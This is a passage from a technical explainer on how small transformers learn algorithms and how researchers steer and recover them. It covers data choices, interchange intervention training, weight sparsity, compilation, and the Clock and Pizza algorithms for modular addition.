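To predict whether a small transformer will learn the intended algorithm for a well-defined task, designers can start by writing that algorithm and its most plausible rivals as C-RASP programs. If the intended algorithm can't be written in C-RASP and the task doesn't depend on lookup, the transformer will probably fail on inputs longer than those in training. If a rival has a shorter program than the intended algorithm, the designers should find the shortest input on which the two give different outputs,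 and include many inputs of at least that length that distinguish them in the training data.

Designers can quickly check for parity-like difficulty by flipping single symbols in random inputs and measuring how often the correct answer changes. If that proportion does not fall as inputs get longer, training may stall before generalisation becomes an issue. If the task probably lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a single pass will not be enough for long inputs. The designers will need a chain of thought, probably with more labels for larger problems.

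None of this predicts how accurate a particular network will be at a particular length, or which random seed will succeed. It is especially hard to predict which positional encoding a task will need. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks needed different encodings and that no existing theory explains why.

The forecasts also transfer poorly to language models. Altabaa and colleagues gave their tasks to five pretrained models with reasoning switched off, and the models failed at the majority task on long inputs, although much smaller networks had learned it from scratch. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested. A language model learns from a mixture of data not designed around a single algorithm, and an analysis of its architecture doesn't account for the effect of that data.

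## Choose data, architecture and training signal to favour it

Designers who expect training to produce an algorithm other than the intended one can change the training. The mildest change is to the examples, but the network can still learn any algorithm that fits them. Designers can also train the internal states directly, force most of the weights to zero, or skip learning and write the algorithm into the weights. Each option tends to give more control over the result than the one before it, but also to have greater drawbacks.

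### Vary the spacing of the examples

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next and copies it, so after "Marie Curie ... Marie" it predicts "Curie". Nelson Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), Kawata, Song and colleagues studied when training produces an induction head and when it produces a rule based on position.

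In their task a special trigger token `t` appears twice, and the network must predict that the token `o`, which followed the first trigger, will also follow the second. Irrelevant tokens `x` fill the rest:

```
training:  x x x t o x x x t   (copy position 5)
test:      x t o x x x x x t   (copy position 3)
```

In every training sequence the two stretches of filler have the same length $\ell$. The second trigger is therefore at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at $(T+1)/2$, so a network can find the answer from $T$ alone. This positional shortcut is correct on every training sequence, but on the test sequence above it copies the filler token at position 5.

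The training data contain no separating input, yet Kawata and colleagues prove that the spread of $\ell$ decides which rule training finds. If $q_\ell$ is the proportion of training sequences with filler length $\ell$, the deciding quantity is the *max-sum ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}$$

When $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of different trigger tokens, the network learns the induction head and handles unequal filler. Above a second threshold of the same order, the network fails on some sequences. $R = 1$ if every training sequence has $\ell = 3$. Values of $\ell$ spread evenly from 3 to 8 give $R \approx 0.27$, and values from 13 to 18 give about 0.20.

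This happens because each training sequence strengthens two links in the attention weights during the first step of gradient descent. One is positional, such as the link from position 9 to position 5. The other ties the trigger to the token after it. Sequences with $\ell = 4$ strengthen a different positional link, from position 11 to position 6, but the same trigger link. Varied spacing therefore divides the positional signal among many links and leaves the trigger signal whole. More kinds of trigger divide the trigger signal instead, which is why the threshold falls as $k$ grows. Both rules can reach the same training loss, so the path that training takes determines which one the model learns.

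The drawback is that the sequences are longer, and the computation in attention grows with the square of their length. If the threshold is exactly $1/k$, the suitable mixture that needs the least computation uses lengths 1 to $k$ with probabilities proportional to the length. With four triggers, these probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

Failures are easy to recognise in this task because the network copies either the token at the midpoint or the one that would be right for the shortest training sequence. Both errors became rarer as Kawata and colleagues widened the range of sequence lengths. This also happened in a three-layer transformer trained with an ordinary optimiser, although the change was less sharp than in the theory. The proof covers one large gradient step on each of two weight matrices in a single-layer network. That network's input also includes the identity of the previous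 token, so half of the induction head is supplied in advance.

### Leave out examples that the network cannot solve

More variety can also favour the wrong algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph (a set of nodes with links between some of them). Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got a whole graph right when it was made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate groups of ten nodes with every possible link inside each group.

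The intended algorithm multiplies matrices. Let $A$ be the table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked or identical, and 0 elsewhere. The entry of $A^k$ for nodes $i$ and $j$ is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ links joins them. Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer in which one attention layer can multiply three copies of its current matrix, so each layer triples the distance covered. Call the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes the graph's *diameter*. A network with $L$ layers can handle every graph whose diameter is at most

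$$d_{\max} = 3^L$$

In a two-layer network, the first layer turns $A$ into $A^3$ and the second turns that into $A^9$, so $d_{\max} = 9$. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart, so two layers are enough for the chains and the failure must come from training. The limit is exact for non-negative weights, because any two-layer network with such weights fails on some graph of diameter 10. Trained two-layer networks, with no restriction on sign, were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to nine links apart and unreliable on pairs farther apart.

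What the networks had learned was partly a heuristic, which predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many links. This is often right on random graphs, but wrong for nodes in two separate, densely linked groups. Under the assumption that relabelling the nodes makes no difference, Ye and colleagues prove that each layer's weight matrix splits into two parts:

$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J$$

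The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of $P$ or $Q$ scales a copy of the matrix that follows it. The term with the identity matrix $I$ keeps information local and computes the powers of $A$. The term with $J$, a matrix of ones, sums values over the whole graph, which gives the link counts the heuristic needs.

A two-layer network can use powers of $A$ to connect only pairs within nine links of each other, so it misses some pairs in a connected graph of diameter 12. Training can lower the loss on those pairs only by strengthening the heuristic part of the network. Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because the heuristic predicts paths that don't exist. The outcome depends on the balance between these effects. This resembles the conflict that D'Amour and colleagues distinguished from underspecification, since the network gets a better training score by adding the heuristic than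 by following the algorithm alone.

Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs of diameter above 9 from the training set. A standard two-layer transformer then generalised to the separate chains, and its results on the dense groups improved too. Leaving in a few graphs above the cutoff did no harm. However, the cutoff can be too low: one-layer networks, whose limit is 3, failed on longer chains when their training graphs had diameters of at most 2.

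This remedy requires no extra computation, but the designers must know the intended algorithm, how much of it the network can carry out, and how much of it each example requires. For graphs, the diameter measures how much an example requires, but it is hard to see what would measure this for ordinary text.

### Train the internal states

Choosing data influences the intermediate steps only indirectly. *Interchange intervention training* acts on them directly, by turning the interchange test into a training signal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the method. It works as follows:

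1. Write the intended algorithm as a high-level causal model, and choose which neurons should hold each variable.
2. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the causal model on the source and record the value of one variable, $V$.
3. Run the causal model on the base with $V$ set to the recorded value. Its output is the target.
4. Run the network on the source, copy the activations of the neurons chosen for $V$, and put them in place while the network runs on the base.
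5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the target.

Write $\mathrm{Swap}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on base $b$ with $V$ taken from source $s$, and $\Pi(V)$ for the chosen neurons. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(\mathrm{Swap}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V)),\; \mathrm{Swap}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V)\big)$$

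and designers can add it to the ordinary training loss. The correction flows back through both runs, so the layers before the swap learn from the source as well as the base.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units and answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

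The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The causal model assigns $x_1$ to the first unit and $x_2$ to the second. If the base is $(0,1)$ and the source is $(1,0)$, swapping the first unit gives the causal model two true values, so it returns "true". In the network the sum is $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so the answer is "false". The network succeeds on the ordinary input $(1,1)$ only because each unit also depends slightly on the other input, which raises the sum to 1.05. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, giving a score of 81.25%. A single training update raises the score to 100% without changing the answer on any ordinary input.

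The swaps can also supply cases that a training set lacks. In the bracket data of Li and colleagues, no string with equal counts has a closing bracket that comes too early. But a designer could take two ordinary training strings, `(())` as the base and `()))` as the source, and swap only the variable $V$, which records whether the depth ever fell below zero. The nesting model then combines equal counts with a violation, so its output is "reject". A network that merely counts would have no record of the violation in the neurons reserved for $V$, so the loss would penalise it.

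If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network provably implements the causal model under the chosen alignment. In practice, designers sample pairs and the loss stays above zero, so they get a measure of how closely the network matches the causal model instead of a proof. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: vision, following navigation instructions, and judging how two sentences relate. In the vision task, the network is given four handwritten digits, one of which indicates which of the other three it must name. On all three tasks, the method did better than data augmentation and multi-task training, both in generalisation and in how closely the networks matched the causal model.

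Interchange intervention training has remained a specialised tool. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on neural networks, includes it as a standard feature. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to predictions for patients with type 1 diabetes and notes that the results can depend on which neurons are chosen. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to train a model that explains the decisions of classifiers that take several kinds of input at once. All of these uses require a causal model to impose, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does.

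### Force most of the weights to zero

Designers without a causal model can still choose an architecture that makes the learned algorithm easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code with nearly all their weights held at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all weights active and gradually reduced how many could be non-zero, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

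To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when they fixed every other component at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same overall loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quote has opened, another records which kind, and an attention head copies this to the end of the string.

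A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues improved both capability and readability by adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed, but they did not manage to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that such models will never be as capable as frontier models.

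Training a model to be sparse can make a circuit readable without making it implement the intended algorithm. One of the tasks was to decide whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`, which depends on how deeply the lists are nested. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts `]]` if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. Its answer therefore depends on the length of the text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long nested list would lower the average and make the full model close only one bracket. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also got the model to close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

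Dense models are the ones people use, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

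*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining the weights separately does not yet give the algorithm they carry out together.

Stronger constraints on the architecture have not ensured that training finds the right algorithm either. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) restricts a transformer so that its trained weights can be converted into a readable program. On the task of reversing a sequence, the restricted network can express a short program that works at every length, but training did not find it. Training found the rest of the solution when the experimenters set the attention weights by hand, but failed when even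 one component of the attention layers started from random values.

### Write the algorithm into the weights

*Neural compilation* goes further and calculates all the weights from a program, with no training. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this for programs in RASP. It works out which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. It then turns each operation into an attention head or an MLP layer, and orders these so that every variable is computed before it is used. The compiled network runs the intended algorithm by construction, and its alignment map is known in advance. This makes it useful for testing interpretability tools, but only people who can already write the program can build one.

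Compilation also gives a standard of comparison for learned networks. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compiled algorithms into graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph draws information from its neighbours. One was Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other. In each round, every node $v$ looks for a shorter route through a neighbour $u$, where $w(u,v)$ is the length of the link between them:

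$$d(v) \leftarrow \min\big(d(v),\; \min_u\,[\,d(u) + w(u,v)\,]\big)$$

The compiled version is always correct. It has about 500 weights and stores four numbers at each node: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the route, and the node's own label. The attention weights select the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance.

Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained networks of a standard design, GATv2, on Bellman–Ford and on two ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search expands outwards from the start in all directions, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before backing up. Some networks saw the intermediate steps of the algorithm during training, and others saw only the answers. On graphs larger than those in training, their average accuracies were:

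| Algorithm | Trained with steps | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

All three were about 99% accurate on sizes they had trained on. Showing the steps did not help, though the two columns are not perfectly comparable because the first includes runs with less favourable settings. Depth-first search probably cannot be split into parallel steps, and Saldyt and Kambhampati think this is why training fails to find it. Breadth-first search was still easy to learn when they stretched its recorded steps to the same length as those of depth-first search.

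The 87% for Bellman–Ford measures only whether the answers were correct. To compare mechanisms, Saldyt and Kambhampati checked whether the trained networks could report the algorithm's intermediate values and whether their attention matched that of the compiled version. The reported values were accurate only for the first few rounds, and the attention patterns were slightly similar at first and then diverged. The same happened with breadth-first search, despite its high scores, and answer accuracy was not strongly related to either measure.

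This is good evidence that the networks did not copy the compiled mechanism, and weaker evidence that they ran a different algorithm. A network may store the right distances in a form its reporting layer cannot decode, or find the same minimum with a different attention pattern. The standard design also makes the intended algorithm awkward to implement, because link lengths affect how much a node attends to a neighbour but are not part of the information it receives. When Saldyt and Kambhampati added link lengths to that information, average accuracy rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, though the best run hardly improved.

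A compiled solution might also serve as a starting point for training. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) proposed this for an earlier kind of network that needed many attempts to reach a good solution when it started from random weights. To see what further training does to the algorithm, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks that began with compiled weights and perfect accuracy. Average accuracy fell to 81% and 82% in two sets of runs. The order of the training examples made a large difference, and at least one run kept its perfect score. Honghua Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar drift in 2022 with a logical reasoning procedure written into a transformer.

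The likely reason is that compiled solutions are fragile. They store essential quantities in single numbers, and small changes to their weights raise the loss more than similar changes to learned solutions do. The noisy steps of ordinary training can easily move the weights away from the compiled solution. Freezing the compiled weights would prevent this, but the surrounding network would then have to learn to use them.

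### Check that the network uses the imposed structure

The loss in interchange training tests the neurons that stand for variables but does not directly constrain the others, which may also influence the output. *Strict* interchange training also requires that the output stay the same when the activations of any component that stands for no variable are swapped. *InterpBench* (2024) combines this with Tracr. It takes the circuit of a compiled program and trains a separate transformer to implement it, so that the algorithm is known but the weights look more like those of an ordinary network. It contains 85 such transformers, plus one based on a simplified circuit from the language model GPT-2, and all of them score 100% on both kinds of swap on their validation data.

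These are the networks for which the method worked. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs with the same procedure. In 21 cases the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight usable networks. An ordinary behavioural test exposed the 21 failures, but a network that gives the right answers by another route would pass it. A high score on swaps can also mislead if the alignment map is too flexible.

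Experiments on introspection show that the effect of such training can be local. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains language models to report on signals inside themselves. It addresses *causal bypass*, in which a model reports correctly without using the internal state the report is about. Intervening on those states during training made the reports more accurate, particularly on out-of-distribution inputs. The improvement carried over to other token positions, but not to neurons or layers where the training had never intervened.

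## Recover the algorithm from a small trained network

Whatever training method the designers used, they still have to find out what the network learned. For small networks trained on a single task, researchers can sometimes recover the whole algorithm. One way is to study the weights and activations until they find a formula that accounts for them, as they did for networks trained on modular addition. Another is to convert the network into a program mechanically and then delete the lines that make no difference.

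### Grokking

In modular addition, the task is to find $c = (a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. With $p = 12$, as on a clock face, the sum of 10 and 3 is 1. A network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols that don't indicate their order or size. It gives every possible answer a score called a *logit* and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this task with $p = 113$, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They wanted to explain *grokking*, in which accuracy on unseen pairs rises suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training pairs. Alethea Power and colleagues had observed this a year earlier.

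Once Nanda's group knew the algorithm, they measured how much the network relied on it throughout training and found three phases. During *memorisation*, the network fits the training pairs without the algorithm. During *circuit formation*, the algorithm gradually forms in the weights, but accuracy on unseen pairs stays low because the memorised answers still interfere. During *cleanup*, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. The last two phases couldn't be seen in training accuracy, which was already perfect.

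### The Clock

The recovered algorithm places the numbers on circles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe three steps and name the procedure the *Clock*:

1. Represent $a$ as the point $(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. Add the two angles. Writing $\alpha$ for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the network can use the identities

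$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each candidate $c$, multiply these by $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ respectively and add the products, which gives $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds the results:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \;\propto\; \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

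Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

An investigator can find the circles by breaking down the embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to its input symbols, into waves of different frequencies. Nanda's group found that only three to eight frequencies mattered in their networks' weights, activations and attention patterns, and confirmed the algorithm with ablations. Step 2 requires multiplication, which most parts of a transformer do poorly. Attention can do it, because an attention head multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input.

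### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot do this. With $p = 59$, they trained an ordinary one-layer transformer and one with fixed, uniform attention, which can only add the two embeddings. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer used the Clock, while the uniform-attention transformer used an algorithm that nobody had described before.

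It starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. So all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the *Pizza*.

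To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values are enough for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting logits have an extra factor:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \;\propto\; \sum_k \Big|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\Big| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

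Because the circuits in trained networks were more complicated than this two-term version, Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by the factor in its logits rather than by an exact circuit. They prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the cosines and sines of two angles contains the factor $\cos((x-y)/2)$, so a network that begins by adding the embeddings cannot easily avoid it.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

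For $p = 7$, $k = 1$, $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the right answer is 0, and $a - b = 3$.

| Candidate $c$ | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

The right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the next-best answer in the Clock, but only about 0.08 higher in the Pizza. The inputs 5 and 2 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The slices are narrow there, and a small error can move the midpoint into the wrong slice.

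Other frequencies compensate for this weakness. At $k = 2$ the same two inputs are close together, and the extra factor is 0.90 instead of 0.22. Adding the logits for $k = 1$, 2 and 3 raises the Pizza's margin on this pair to 1.52 and the Clock's to 3.5.

The Clock also needs more than one frequency when $p$ is large. With $p = 59$, neighbouring answers are so close on the circle that a single frequency gives a margin of only 0.006. The Pizza's single-frequency margin on the worst pairs is about 0.00015, which ordinary numerical noise could easily overwhelm.

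### How to tell the two apart

A network running either algorithm can correctly answer all 3,481 pairs when $p = 59$, so we can't tell from its answers which one it runs. Zhong and colleagues therefore had to look at the logits and at what happened when they altered the network.

One test measures how each logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The Pizza adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. On a scale where 100% means the two responses are identical, their average similarity was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the ordinary one.

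Another test uses the factor that depends on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logits of the correct answers vary among pairs with the same $a-b$, and divided this by their variation among all pairs. A low ratio means that $a-b$ explains most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

The most direct evidence came from removing all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%. The fixed-attention network also contained three fainter circles at double the main frequencies, where pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles become neighbours. With all six circles, it got every pair right.

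Zhong and colleagues also compared the formulas directly with the logits of the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. An investigator who had thought only of the Clock might well have taken 75% as rough confirmation that the network used it. The ordinary network also departed from the Clock formula, though by less. Its logits on a single circle varied with $a+b$, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network carries out the final step imperfectly.

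Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the algorithm that networks learned changed from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before this happened. They suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than it benefits attention. So a change in architecture that doesn't affect accuracy can determine which algorithm a network learns.

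These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Among one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, 34% met that condition, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those networks for later study.

### One algorithm behind them all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and other reported solutions are versions of a single algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory that can be used to split a calculation into smaller ones. For example, you can identify any whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainder after division by 7 is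 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

Each of these lists is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so it has no useful cosets, but a neuron that follows a wave can pick out something similar. For example, when $p = 7$ and the right answer is 0, a wave of frequency 1 is positive at 6, 0 and 1. A wave of frequency 3 is positive at 2, 0 and 5, because adding 5 to a number moves it one step round that circle ($3 \times 5 = 15$, which leaves remainder 1). The two sets have only 0 in common. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets*, and they call the algorithm that combines them the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

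This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, five frequencies are enough when $p = 59$, and 11 are enough when $p$ is a thousand times larger. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $p$, as predicted. But the theorem leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, so it may understate how many frequencies a Pizza network needs.

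They trained networks with one to four layers, over many settings and seeds, and replaced neurons with fitted waves. MLPs remained fully accurate even with the neurons in every layer replaced. In transformers, simple waves were enough for the first layer, but later layers needed more complicated ones. When $p$ was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. This supports the comparison with the theorem, though the networks often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that have no exact coset.

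One exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns nearly every possible frequency rather than just a few. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

McCracken and colleagues' claim of universality also seems to conflict with the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles. The conflict may come partly from what each group measured. The test for circles checks whether each main direction of the embeddings follows a single wave, while McCracken and colleagues looked at the neurons. A direction that mixes two frequencies fails the test, even if each neuron later in the network follows only one.

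### When two algorithms count as the same

The Clock and the Pizza could both be versions of one algorithm and still be different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a definition that makes this precise. They call a high-level algorithm an *interpretation*, and any network that it correctly describes an *implementation*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. For approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations:

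$$d(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\mathrm{Impl}(A_1),\ \mathrm{Impl}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

where $d_H$ is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The answer depends on a chosen level of detail, since this determines which variables an interpretation contains. Sun and Toneva argue that any definition without such a choice has absurd consequences.

For example, consider an interchange intervention on modular addition with $p = 7$, where the pairs $(5,2)$ and $(0,0)$ both sum to 0. An investigator takes the vector that represents the sum at frequency 1 in a run on $(0,0)$ and puts it into a run on $(5,2)$. If the network uses the Clock algorithm, this should change nothing, because the vector depends only on the sum. If it uses the Pizza algorithm, this frequency's logits should become 4.5 times as large. The two algorithms are therefore different if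 the interpretation includes the vector's length, but the same if it records only which answer each frequency favours, because the swap doesn't change that answer in either algorithm.

At the coarsest level, an interpretation describes only inputs and outputs, so even a lookup table counts as equivalent to the Clock. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is more informative because it rules out lookup tables and makes predictions about neurons and frequencies. It is probably the right level for designers who want to know whether a network adds or memorizes. Designers who plan to compress the network need to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because compression is likely to cause a Pizza network's first errors on nearly opposite pairs of inputs.

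Sun and Toneva also propose a test called *congruity*, which does not require anyone to describe the algorithms. They create variants of each network that share its algorithm by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour. They then measure whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If they detect no difference in resemblance, the congruity is close to 1.

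They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two algorithms can therefore be partly alike, and a measure of degree fits the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes-or-no answer does. But the test compares internal states only up to linear transformations, so it could miss more complicated similarities.

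### The dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. The task is to find the result of applying one permutation after another. Both this and modular addition are examples of *group multiplication*.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which would generalise the Clock. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that the networks use cosets. One coset contains every permutation that moves object 2 to place 4. If the first permutation is in this coset and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, together they move object 2 to place 1.

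The two accounts are hard to separate because a permutation matrix records this kind of fact, with a 1 in the entry for "object 2 goes to place 4". McCracken and colleagues consider the matrix account refuted and cite the coset result in support of their own theory. Later in 2024, however, Wilson Wu and colleagues argued that both explanations were incomplete and gave a fuller description intended to unify them. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that their theory extends to all groups, because they have not studied the groups between the simplest and the most complex.

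### Convert the network into a program

Work on modular addition relied on people recognising a pattern. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the search for the algorithm. Its four-stage method converts a trained transformer into a program in a variant of RASP, a programming language that mirrors transformer operations.

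1. *Rewrite the network exactly.* Each input position starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The score that an attention head gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is therefore

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\, (E t_j + P p_j)$$

where $t$ and $p$ indicate the token and the position, $E$ and $P$ convert them into vectors, and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's weights. Multiplying out gives four terms. The matrix in one of them, $E^\top Q^\top K E$, has a row and a column for every token, so one can read it as a table of which tokens attend to which. Repeating this through all the layers gives a program with a separate variable for every route through the network.

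2. *Prune.* An optimiser gives each connection an adjustable gate and can replace the connection with a learned constant. It minimises the difference between the pruned and original outputs plus a penalty for every connection it keeps. Different penalties give programs of different lengths.

3. *Replace what remains with standard operations.* The method tries substituting simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position".

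4. *Compare.* The program's match accuracy is the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position. Huang and colleagues accept the shortest program that reaches 90%.

*Layer normalisation* rescales each vector before it enters a component, by a factor that normally varies with the input. The exact rewriting depends on the assumption that a constant can replace this factor without much effect.

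Pruning is essential because the rewritten programs can be very long. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program, which calculates the proportion of each symbol and picks the symbol with the largest.

Standard operations replaced only 34% of the attention patterns, 30% of the output matrices and 19% of the MLP operations in the final programs. For the rest, someone has to interpret a table of numbers. In the sorting program, for example, the table describes an attention pattern that favours the smallest number larger than the current one.

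### A recovered program for brackets

One of the networks had learned brackets nested at most four deep. Its task was to report, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. The recovered program, in simplified notation, is:

```
shares  := average of all tokens so far
allowed := f(shares)
output  := sigmoid(allowed)
```

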